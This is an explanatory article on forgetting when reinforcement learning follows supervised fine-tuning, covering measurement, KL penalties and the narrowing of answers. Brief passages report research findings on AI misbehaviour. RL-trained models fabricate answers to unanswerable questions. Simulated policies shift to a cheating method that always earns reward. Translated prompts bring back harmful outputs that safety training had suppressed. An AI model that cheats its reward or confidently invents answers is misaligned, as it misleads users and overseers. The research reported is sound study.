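# Forgetting of supervised fine-tuning during reinforcement learning

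## Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a modern AI model in stages. After a broad first stage, they often use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate examples of good behaviour. They then switch to reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries out responses or actions and a numerical reward determines which of them become more likely. RL can weaken or erase part of what the earlier stages taught. Researchers call this forgetting, and they measure it as a drop, after further training, in something the earlier model did well. It occurs in language models, game-playing agents and robots, but its severity varies widely, and in some experiments RL has preserved earlier abilities or even restored lost ones.

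### Policies, examples and rewards

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a situation. For a game-playing agent, the situation is the state of the game and the actions are the legal moves. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a policy in which the situation is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Every training stage adjusts the same parameters, the numbers inside the network, so a change that helps in one situation can alter the policy in others.

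In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that this gives the model general knowledge, but the model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes it better at following instructions by training it on prompts paired with good responses. The SFT loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to these responses. An example with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the average, and one with probability 0.05 contributes 3.00, so a lower loss means a closer fit. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* that SFT is closely related to behavioural cloning, where an agent imitates an expert's recorded actions.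 In both methods, a small error can lead the policy into situations that no demonstration covers, where further errors accumulate.

RL needs prompts and a way of scoring, but no example responses. In each step the training program samples several responses from the current policy, scores them, and raises the probability of those that beat the average while lowering the rest. For a simplified model that picks one answer from a fixed list, *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives the expected step exactly. Let *s(a)* be the internal score that the model converts into the probability π(*a*) of answer *a*. Then

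$$\Delta s(a) \;\propto\; \pi(a)\,\bigl(R(a)-\bar R\bigr)$$

where *R(a)* is the reward for the answer and *R̄* is the average reward under the current policy. Suppose three answers have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the middle one is correct and earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.3, so the middle answer's score moves by +0.21 units and the others by −0.18 and −0.03.

An SFT step on the same correct answer would move its score by 1 − π(*a*), here 0.7. The gap is much larger for rare answers. If the policy gives the correct answer one time in a thousand, the RL step moves that answer's score by about 0.001 and the SFT step moves it by 0.999. RL therefore works mostly by shifting probability among answers that the model already gives, whereas SFT can add answers that it does not already give.

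On-policy data are samples from the model being trained. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that SFT examples are off-policy even when an earlier version of the model generated them, because they do not come from the current policy.

Most RL on language models uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network to estimate the average reward, and it stops pushing a token's probability further once that probability has left a narrow band around its value at sampling time. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the band but replaces the second network with the average reward over a group of responses to the same prompt.

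Either algorithm can use either of two sources of reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which response people would prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answer, for instance by running code the model wrote against a set of tests.

Many recipes also keep a reference model, which is a frozen copy of an earlier model, usually the SFT model. They subtract a KL penalty from the reward, and the penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists recent recipes for tool-using models that omit this penalty, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Without it, the objective has no term that ties the policy to what it learned in SFT.

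### KL divergence in two directions

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, over all outcomes, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The result depends on which distribution is used to weight the average.

Take a reference model that uses two equally good phrasings, A and B, half the time each, and suppose RL moves the policy to 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B. Averaging over the policy gives the reverse KL:

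$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.5}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.5}\approx 0.64$$

Averaging over the reference model gives the forward KL:

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01}\approx 1.61$$

If the probability of B falls further, to 0.0001, the reverse KL rises slightly to 0.69 and the forward KL rises sharply to 3.91. In this example, the forward KL grows without limit as B becomes rarer, but the reverse KL never exceeds 0.693.

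The KL penalty in RL is a reverse KL. It is large when the policy gives responses that the reference model would almost never give, but small when the policy abandons half of what the reference model used to do. Lambert shows that minimising the SFT loss amounts to minimising a forward KL from the distribution of examples to the policy. The penalty can therefore stay small while the policy's fit to the SFT examples gets much worse.

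### Why supervised training usually comes first

An RL step has no learning signal when every sampled response earns the same reward, because no response beats the average. On a task that is too hard for the model, all the rewards are zero and the parameters don't change. SFT can improve the policy enough that some samples succeed.

Clay and colleagues measured this with a deliberately trivial task, reproducing one film quotation exactly, under an all-or-nothing reward. Without extra SFT, the open model Qwen3-8B never produced the line in 10,000 samples, either before or after RL. When SFT had first raised the rate to 42.8%, RL raised it to 100%. A low starting rate can be enough. Qwen2-7B began at 3.5% without the extra SFT and reached 99.9%, although Qwen2-1.5B, which began at 0.3%, ended below 1%.

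Changing the reward or the training data can also help RL get started when a model rarely or never solves a problem. On a competition mathematics problem in the same study, an all-or-nothing reward raised a model's score from 3.9% to 10.2%, while partial credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. That reward was designed for a single problem, so the result shows that partial credit can work but doesn't provide a general method. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a path-finding puzzle that it never solved at the outset. The model learned nothing under four RL methods, including two that score intermediate steps. Adding smaller puzzles to the training set got learning started without any SFT, but only when the smaller puzzles required the same kind of search.

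SFT also affects which methods RL can draw on. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained three versions of a small model to solve disguised arithmetic problems. One reasoned forwards, one reasoned backwards, and one used either method at random. All three scored about 80% after SFT. After RL on longer problems, the forward-only model scored roughly 60% and the backward-only model roughly 50%. The model trained on both methods scored above 95%, because RL taught it which method suited which problem. No new method appeared during RL. If that holds more widely, a method lost from the policy during RL may be hard to recover through RL, though Clay and colleagues saw new solution paths under their partial-credit reward.

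Developers of large models order the training stages partly for these reasons and partly for simpler ones, such as making the output readable. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL directly after pretraining. The model reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For R1, the company began with SFT on thousands of conversational examples, then ran RL, a second round of SFT and a second round of RL. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar sequence of stages for Qwen3. Repeating stages makes forgetting harder to study, because a later SFT stage can repair or hide what the model forgot during the earlier RL.

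### What reinforcement learning can cost

"Forgetting" can mean several things, and a training run can show one without the others. The most literal meaning is a worse fit to the SFT examples. Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, proved that if SFT has matched the distribution of examples perfectly, RL on the same kind of prompts cannot lower the SFT loss. This is nearly true by definition, because a perfect match already has the lowest possible loss. A higher SFT loss doesn't necessarily mean a worse model, since the policy may only have dropped one of two equally good phrasings.

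Losing ability on tasks outside the RL training set matters more to users. A model trained by RL on mathematics might get worse at translation or at recalling facts. The effect seems to depend on model size. Wang and colleagues describe an early study at Anthropic in which RLHF lowered standard benchmark scores for small models but raised nearly all of them for models of 13 and 52 billion parameters.

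RL can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews earlier work in which RL often concentrated probability on one dominant kind of output. An average score can hide this. For example, a model that solves every problem in a set 30% of the time scores half as high on a single attempt as a model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With ten attempts per problem, however, the first model gets at least one correct answer on about 97% of problems, and the second still on 60%. Researchers call this measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Clay and colleagues cite a similar finding, in which RL-trained models scored higher at small *k* but the models they started from caught up as *k* grew.

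A model can also lose dispositions during RL, such as a tendency to refuse or to admit ignorance. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that standard RL could cut a model's rate of refusing unanswerable questions by more than 80%, so that it confidently made up answers instead. This may be because ordinary mathematics training doesn't reward recognising that a question has no answer. Making unanswerable problems 10% of the training data largely restored appropriate refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

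In each of these cases, a lower score could mean that the knowledge is gone or only that it has become harder to elicit. Later training gives some evidence about which is true. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports that SFT lowered performance on problems unlike the training data, and that subsequent RL restored it unless SFT had run for too long. Recovery from a reward alone suggests that the ability was still in the parameters. Failure to recover is weaker evidence of erasure, because another prompt or training method might have elicited the ability.

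Not every change is a loss. An SFT model copies the mistakes in its examples, and developers add RL partly to remove them. Forgetting is unwanted when the model loses something the developer would have kept, which can be hard to recognize during training. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) describe an agent for the dungeon game NetHack that lost its skill at a puzzle level. Playing that level brings no immediate reward but unlocks equipment the agent needs later.

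### A conflict in the evidence

RL can quickly make a pretrained agent lose skills it already has. Wołczyk and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm four tasks in a fixed order: hammering in a nail, pushing an object into place, pulling a bolt out of a wall, and pushing an object around a wall. The pretrained policy could already do the last two. Because the order was fixed, RL began with practice on the first two, and after 100,000 steps the success rate on the final task had dropped to zero. The skill returned only after much more training. The policy still gave the original actions a lower probability than before RL, so it had learned a different solution rather than recovering the old one.

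Several studies of language models find that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. RL hardly changed its scores on unrelated benchmarks, while SFT produced similar gains on the trained tasks but lowered those scores substantially. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that retention dipped early under RL and then recovered, whereas under SFT it kept falling. The pattern has exceptions. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, one SFT model beat the RL models on a hard science test outside its training data.

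Whether a model forgets during RL does not depend only on whether it is a robot policy or a language model. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a robot policy, and it too kept its other skills better under RL than under SFT. When Clay and colleagues gave the open language model OLMo 3 random rewards on 10,000 varied prompts, its scores in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following all collapsed at around step 400. With random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, its score on school-level mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores in general knowledge and instruction following barely changed. Random rewards are not a realistic way to train a product, but these results show that RL on a language model is not inherently harmless.

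The two bodies of work also measure different things. The robot study tests whether a skill survives until the agent needs it later in the task it is learning. The language studies mostly test whether RL damages unrelated abilities less than SFT does, and RL can do less damage than SFT while still doing some. It is therefore unclear how much of the conflict comes from the choice of measure, and how much from the situations encountered during training, the behaviour rewarded and how far the policy moves from its starting point.

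## How forgetting is measured

Researchers measure forgetting by scoring a model's answers or by computing the probabilities it gives to earlier responses. The two methods can give conflicting results for the same training run. A model can shift most of its probability to new responses and still solve a task, or fail a long task after changing only a few of its actions.

### Average scores on other tasks

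The most common measure is the average drop in accuracy on tasks that the new training did not target. For *M* such tasks, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, define it as

$$\Delta_d=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bigl[A(\pi_0,T_j)-A(\pi_1,T_j)\bigr]$$

where π₀ is the model before training, π₁ is the model after it, and *A* is the share of correct answers on task *T*. A positive value means forgetting. They trained language models on one of three tasks: following checkable instructions, answering general-knowledge questions or solving arithmetic puzzles. They then tested each model on the other two tasks, a mathematics benchmark and two safety benchmarks.

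Training that teaches a model nothing usually causes no forgetting either, so the drop in performance on other tasks is hard to interpret without the gain on the target task. Chen and colleagues report both. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings to compare how much forgetting RL and SFT cause at the same level of performance on the new task.

An average can hide large losses. If a model loses 20 points on one of five tasks and gains 5 on each of the others, Δ*d* is zero. The result also depends on which tasks researchers include. *CapTrack* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds that most tested only a small fraction of the abilities that matter in real use, mainly factual knowledge. Factual questions might miss losses like those in *ACLArena* (2026), where a self-distillation method raised a multi-step search score from 25.0 to 38.0, while instruction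 following fell from 84.8 to 53.6 and a telecom benchmark fell from 45.9 to 21.7.

### Probabilities of earlier responses

The SFT loss on held-out examples directly measures how well the policy still fits what SFT taught it. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter model to label sentences as grammatically acceptable or unacceptable, then ran GRPO with a reward for correct labels. The loss on the test examples jumped as soon as RL began and eventually rose above the original model's loss before SFT. The higher loss doesn't show that the model became worse at judging grammar, since a policy that gives the right label in different words can also have a high loss.

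Validation loss can also fail to reveal forgetting, because it measures performance only on the dataset used to compute it. *TMS* (2026) reports an SFT run in which validation loss fell from 1.88 to 0.92 while accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 66.9% to 59.1%.

Two other measures use nearly the same calculation as the SFT loss. For any source of responses *q*,

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\bigl[\ln \pi(y\mid x)\bigr]=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)+H(q)$$

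where *H(q)* is the entropy of *q*, which does not depend on the policy. If *q* is the distribution of SFT examples, the left-hand side is the SFT loss. If *q* is the model before RL, the first term on the right is the forward KL from the starting model. If *q* is an old game or robot policy, the left-hand side is the negative log-likelihood of its actions. The measures therefore differ in whose responses they use and in which situations, and all of them get worse when the policy adopts an equally good alternative.

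KL divergence from the starting model is convenient because it needs no earlier training data. Shenfeld and colleagues compute it on prompts from the new task. *GFT* (2026) uses the average KL on the training data as a proxy for forgetting, alongside benchmark scores. But KL only measures how much the behaviour has changed, and on the new task the behaviour is supposed to change. KL predicted benchmark losses well in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. However, *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that a larger KL often went with less forgetting on one of two datasets, though each comparison had only six data points.

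For agents, Wołczyk and colleagues computed the log-likelihood of the pretrained policy's actions in the last stage of their robot task, which showed where in the task the policy had changed. The policy still gave high probability to some of the original actions after its success rate had dropped to zero. Small errors add up in long tasks. A policy that acts correctly at 99% of steps completes 200 steps without a mistake only about 13% of the time. By 500,000 training steps, the likelihood had collapsed on all the recorded attempts. The agent later relearned the task in a different way, so this measure still showed forgetting after the agent could do the task again.

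### Counting individual answers

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's answers to each question before and after training. A 1→0 flip is a question the model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards, and a 0→1 flip is the reverse. The paper measures forgetting as the share of 1→0 flips, and what it calls backward transfer as the share of 0→1 flips. The change in average accuracy is only backward transfer minus forgetting.

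A small change in average accuracy can hide large gains and losses. When the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder was instruction-tuned, its average accuracy after a correction for guessing fell only from 66.2% to 65.8%, because 8.6 points of gains nearly offset 8.9 points of forgetting. The model gained 20.3 points and lost 3.0 on mathematics problems with free-form answers, but gained 2.8 and lost 16.6 on questions about sports and films.

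The correction matters because many benchmarks are multiple-choice, and a lucky guess before training can look like forgetting afterwards. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among *k* options. Each lucky guess then comes with *k* − 1 wrong ones on average, so a model with accuracy *a* gets a share (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) of the questions right by luck. They multiply this by the error rate after training to estimate the flips due to chance:

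$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and raw forgetting is 10 points. Before training, the model gets 0.2/3, or 6.7%, of the questions right by luck. Multiplying this share by the error rate after training, 0.3, shows that chance accounts for 2 points of the raw forgetting, which leaves 8. The paper gives about 6 points for this example, which does not match its formula.

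The formula can also correct too little, because questions that a model guessed at before training are more likely than average to be ones it still doesn't know. For example, under the same assumptions, an unchanged model that scores 80% on a four-option test knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses at the other 26.7%. If it guesses afresh each time, a guess is right the first time and wrong the second with probability 1/4 × 3/4, so 5% of all questions flip from right to wrong. The formula removes only 1.3 points, leaving 3.7 points of measured forgetting even though the model forgot nothing.

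Real models often repeat their guesses, which makes this error smaller. Harmon and colleagues also tried a stricter count that included only questions on which pairs of repeated runs agreed both before and after training, and the overall trends stayed the same.

*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) uses a simpler item-level measure. It sorts questions by whether the model answers them correctly, trains the model on those it got wrong, and measures forgetting on those it got right. Without a correction, this measure counts every lucky guess that later fails as forgetting. In the example of the unchanged model, about 6% of the "mastered" questions would appear forgotten.

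### Forgetting by training stage

Harmon and colleagues applied their measure to nearly 30 pairs of models, each a model before and after further training, on about 100 sub-benchmarks. They ran each test at least three times and allowed most models up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The table gives the overall results in percentage points, corrected for guessing.

| Further training | Models | Forgotten | Gained |
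|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder (four sizes) | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
| Pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Coder, Llama 3.1 | 6.7–13.0 | 7.4–11.4 |
| Reasoning training from a base model | QwQ-32B and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4–9.3 | 10.0–15.4 |
| Reasoning training from a base model | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B | 21.4 | 6.7 |
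| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1, LIMO | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, much data | INTELLECT-2, OpenThinker, OpenMath2, Nemotron code models | 1.3–28.8 | 1.4–9.7 |

Harmon and colleagues call forgetting of between 10% and 20% moderate, so most of these results are low or moderate. Larger models usually forgot less. In the s1.1 family, for instance, forgetting fell from 7.7 points at 7 billion parameters to 3.9 at 32 billion. Training base models to reason produced the largest gains, especially in mathematics, though some of these gains probably reflect better instruction following rather than new ability.

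Results varied widely among models trained on large amounts of data. OpenMath2, trained on mathematics alone, lost 28.8 points, and two models trained on code lost 14.9 and 17.7. The OpenThinker models, trained on a broader mix, lost between 2.9 and 12.6. Broader data seems to protect earlier knowledge, but the models also differed in size and starting point.

Results by category can mislead. Forgetting was often highest in "culture", but that category contains only two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations. A small loss can also be a large share of what the model could do before. OpenMath2 lost only 1.9 points on free-form mathematics, but its starting model could solve only 3.7% of those problems. It gained 14.6 points on other problems.

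This study cannot isolate the effect of RL because its main analysis pools SFT and RL in the reasoning stages. An appendix compares the two groups and finds no systematic difference, but the models in them differ in starting point, data and amount of training. Results also varied widely among models trained with RL: Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct lost 21.4 points, while INTELLECT-2 lost only 1.3. INTELLECT-2 also gained only 1.4 points, so its training may have changed it little. To measure how much forgetting RL itself causes, researchers need to test the same model immediately before and after the RL stage.

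Harmon and colleagues also tried to undo forgetting by merging each model with the version it came from through weight averaging, but this did not work reliably. Merging Qwen2.5-Coder with its base model harmed both general and coding-model abilities, and merging OpenThinker3 with its starting model often produced endless repetition. Merging the original OpenThinker improved it slightly. Its parameters had moved by only 1.8% of the size of the original weights, compared with about 20% for OpenThinker3 and 87% for Qwen2.5-Coder. This suggests that averaging works only when the two models are close together, but there were only three cases, and earlier work often merged eight or more models at once.

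### Other reasons for a lower score

A correct answer can be marked wrong because of its format. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs, or gave a number when the test required a letter. They used a second language model to extract the answers, which reduced the apparent losses of Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct but left the overall trends unchanged. Niu and colleagues had a similar problem when they ran SFT after RL, so they searched the whole output for the final label instead of requiring an exact format.

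*ACLArena* tracks valid formatting and truncated answers separately from accuracy. RL on search tasks without earlier SFT reduced the share of valid outputs and increased truncation. These changes matter to a user who needs a particular format, but they are not a loss of the underlying knowledge.

The prompt also affects how much forgetting is measured. When Harmon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder models questions in a chat template without examples, the models appeared to have forgotten a great deal. Much of this apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples. Using the same prompt before and after training is not always fair, because a base model may need examples that an instruction-tuned model does not.

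Small benchmarks add sampling noise. A year's AIME benchmark combines two mathematics contests of 15 problems each, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. Repeated runs reduce the noise from random sampling, but they don't make 30 problems representative of mathematics as a whole.

Measured forgetting depends on which checkpoints (saved versions of the model) are compared before and after RL. In *SignalReasoner* (2026), validation loss fell to about 0.684 during SFT and then rose to about 0.71. RL from the final SFT checkpoint gave noticeably lower accuracy than RL from an earlier one. If researchers report only the last SFT checkpoint, they may blame RL for damage that began during SFT. The timing of the later test also matters. In the random-reward experiment with OLMo 3, a test well before step 400 would not have shown the collapse.

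Contaminated benchmarks, whose questions also appear in the training data, can make forgetting look larger or smaller than it is. If a model memorised the questions during pretraining, a later drop in its score may mean that it lost the memorised answers rather than a general ability. If the questions appear in the RL data, the model may keep a high score on them while getting worse at similar questions it hasn't seen. Questions written after the training data were collected avoid both problems.

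### Erased or suppressed knowledge

Fine-tuning can lower a model's score on a task without removing the ability to do it. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) propose that a language model implicitly infers which task a prompt poses and then applies the matching ability. In Harmon and colleagues' summary, fine-tuning skews this inference rather than erasing the ability.

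A model's score could fall sharply without any loss of ability if the model recognises the task less often. Suppose it solves 90% of the problems of some kind when it recognises the task, and none when it doesn't. If it recognises the task 95% of the time before further training and 40% of the time afterwards, its score falls from about 86% to 36%.

To test whether fine-tuning had erased an ability, Kotha and colleagues changed prompts to look less like the fine-tuning data while still requiring that ability. Since most fine-tuning data are in English, they translated the prompts into other languages. This recovered some abilities that had seemed lost, including the ability to learn from examples in the prompt after instruction tuning. It also brought back some harmful outputs that safety training had suppressed. Abilities could similarly seem lost after RL if the model comes to treat an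 ambiguous prompt as the kind of task that earned a reward.

Giving the coding models worked examples, as Harmon and colleagues did, is the same kind of test. If a few examples restore the score, the model probably still had the knowledge and needed help with the task or the answer format. If the examples contain the answers, though, the test measures what the model can copy from the prompt. The method is less suitable for safety behaviour, because examples of good or bad answers directly influence how the model responds.

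Researchers can also check whether forgotten knowledge survives by briefly retraining the model on some of the forgotten material and testing it on the rest. They need to give the same retraining to a comparison model that never had the ability, because a quick recovery might only mean that the task is easy to learn. If the original model recovers much faster than the comparison model learns, or regains facts that the retraining didn't include, some of the old knowledge probably survived.

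Wołczyk and colleagues' robot experiment compared a pretrained agent with one trained from scratch. Under ordinary RL, the pretrained agent learned the full sequence of tasks hardly any faster, because its earlier training gave it almost no advantage by the time it reached the later tasks. The network's internal representations had also changed irreversibly early in RL, which suggests that the pretrained skills were erased rather than that the agent failed to recognise the task.

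## How reward reshapes the supervised distribution

After SFT, a model can usually answer the same prompt in several ways. RL changes how often it uses each one, and can make some so rare that they effectively disappear. When the objective includes a KL penalty, the optimal policy has an exact formula, which gives a baseline for judging real training runs.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

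Let π_ref be the reference model, *r(x, y)* the reward for response *y* to prompt *x*, and β the weight of the KL penalty. RL then maximises the average reward minus β times the reverse KL from the reference model. The policy that reaches the maximum is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *Z(x)* makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, rewrite the objective for an arbitrary policy π on one prompt:

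$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term β ln *Z* does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when the last term is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

The optimum multiplies each reference probability by exp(*r*/β) and rescales the results, which statisticians call an exponential tilt. A response that the reference model never gives stays at zero, but a very rare one can become the most likely. With β = 0.05, a response that starts at a probability of one in a million and is the only one to earn a reward of 1, against 0 for all others, ends at 99.8%. Real training would almost never reach that value, because the model has to sample a response before RL can reinforce it. The formula gives the result of unlimited training, and a run of a few hundred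 steps may stop far from it.

### The effect on the SFT loss

This formula underlies Niu and colleagues' proof that RL cannot lower the SFT loss of a perfectly fitted model when both stages draw on the same prompts. The SFT model serves as the reference model. Taking the negative logarithm of π* and averaging over the examples gives the change in loss:

$$\Delta L=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\ln Z(x)-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)]\Bigr]$$

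By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least as large as the exponential of the average. *Z* is the average of exp(*r*/β) under the reference model, so ln *Z* is at least the average of *r*/β, and the change cannot be negative. It is zero only when all the responses the reference model gives to a prompt have the same reward. The change also equals the forward KL from the reference model to the new policy.

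Suppose the SFT examples contain two responses to a prompt, each half the time, with rewards of 1 and 0, and let β = 0.5. The tilt multiplies the better response's probability by e², or 7.39, and leaves the other's unchanged. After rescaling, the better response has a probability of 0.88 and the other 0.12. The SFT loss rises by 0.43 nats, from 0.69 to 1.13. With a heavier penalty, β = 2, the better response's probability rises only to 0.62, and the loss rises by 0.03 nats. With β = 0.1, the other response's probability falls almost to zero, and the loss rises by 4.31 nats.

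The 0.43 nats would be the same whether the low-reward response was a factual error the developer wanted to remove or a good phrasing the reward model underrated.

The loss can fall if the SFT model does not fit its data perfectly. For example, if the examples always contain the better response but the SFT model gives it only half the time, the same tilt lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.13. The theorem also depends on its assumption about prompts, so when the SFT data cover many subjects and the RL data cover only mathematics, it does not apply to the other subjects. The effect on those subjects depends on how changes to shared parameters carry over to them.

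In the grammar-labelling experiment of Niu and colleagues, which used Qwen3-0.6B and 10,657 English sentences, the SFT loss rose as soon as RL began. The theorem probably does not explain this rise, although it would suggest one. Each sentence has one correct label, which earned a reward of +1, and any other answer earned −1. If the example responses earn +1, the highest possible reward, then ln *Z* cannot exceed 1/β, and the formula gives a fall in the loss or no change.

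Something outside the theorem must have raised the loss. One possible cause is output format. The reward required a strict format, and SFT models sometimes gave the right label in a form that received −1. RL would then have moved probability away from the wording that SFT taught.

### Equally rewarded responses

The exponential tilt multiplies the probabilities of two equally rewarded responses by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed. Plain policy-gradient training, with no KL penalty, does not preserve this ratio. In the simplified model with a fixed list of answers, the size of an answer's update depends on its probability as well as its advantage (its reward minus the average).

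Suppose answers A, B and C have probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, and rewards 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.4, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.6. With a step size of 1, A's score rises by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and B's by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, while C's falls by 0.24. A and B earn the same reward, but A's score rises three times as much because the model samples A three times as often. The ratio of A's probability to B's therefore grows from 3 to about 3.4.

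The effect becomes large over a long run. If the steps are very small, A has about 95% of the probability and B about 4% by the time C has fallen to 1%. A policy that kept the original ratio of A to B would have 74% on A and 25% on B at that point. B's probability first rises above its initial 10% and later drops below it, although B earns full reward throughout.

The research group Geodesic gives a short proof that the ratio of π(A) to π(B) always grows. The logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two answers' scores, and it changes at a rate of (π(A) − π(B)) times their shared advantage. That rate is positive as long as A is likelier and some worse answer still has probability. Geodesic also simulated training on finite samples. Even when two good answers began equally likely, individual runs drifted towards whichever one the policy happened to sample early. Small batches and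 high learning rates made the drift larger.

Reinforcement learning can temporarily favor a more likely answer over one that earns more reward. In another of Geodesic's simulations, honest attempts at a task succeeded 80% of the time, while a cheating method always earned the reward. Policies that began with little cheating learned the honest method first and moved to cheating only after much more training. The simulations used models with three possible actions, and Geodesic does not present them as proof that language models behave the same way.

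*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* derives a similar contrast for a policy that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training with a very small but nonzero KL penalty eventually preserves the base model's preferences among the surviving strategies, whereas without the penalty the policy collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start.

The model can still answer this prompt correctly after losing B, since A is also correct. In the simplified model, the expected RL step never lowers the total probability of correct answers to the prompt it trains on. Losing B does harm if another problem needs the method that B used.

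### Fewer problems solved in many attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RLVR narrows the range of problems that a model can solve. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, sampling up to 1,024 answers per problem. With one attempt, the RL models were clearly better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

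The table shows how the two measures changed as Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, with 821 similar problems held out for testing. All figures in the table are percentages.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
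| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, the single-attempt test score rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4, so the later part of the run lost more coverage for less improvement. However, when Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, pass@256 on the test problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of the six matched or slightly exceeded the base model.

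Changes in pass@256 come mostly from problems that the model solves very rarely. If the success rate on a problem falls from 2% to 0.1%, average accuracy hardly changes, but the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls from 99% to 23%. Pass@256 can therefore fall because correct answers have become rarer, even if the model has lost no knowledge.

Yue and colleagues found that RL models solved almost no problems that their base models couldn't already solve. Of 30 contest problems, the base model solved 23, and the RL version solved 19 of those and no others. On a sample of programming problems, the RL version failed four that the base model had solved, but solved one that the base model had not. The base model also assigned high probability to the RL model's solutions, which suggests that RL had selected among solutions the base model could already produce.

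More confident sampling seems to explain only part of the narrowing, since raising the RL model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's recovered only some of the loss. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower than training without it. The fixed ratio between equally good responses holds at the optimum, which a run with so light a penalty may never come near.

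The mathematics runs started from pretrained base models with no SFT stage, so they show what RL does to the variety left by pretraining. The programming and visual reasoning runs started from instruction-tuned models and showed the same pattern.

### Lucky answers and new solutions

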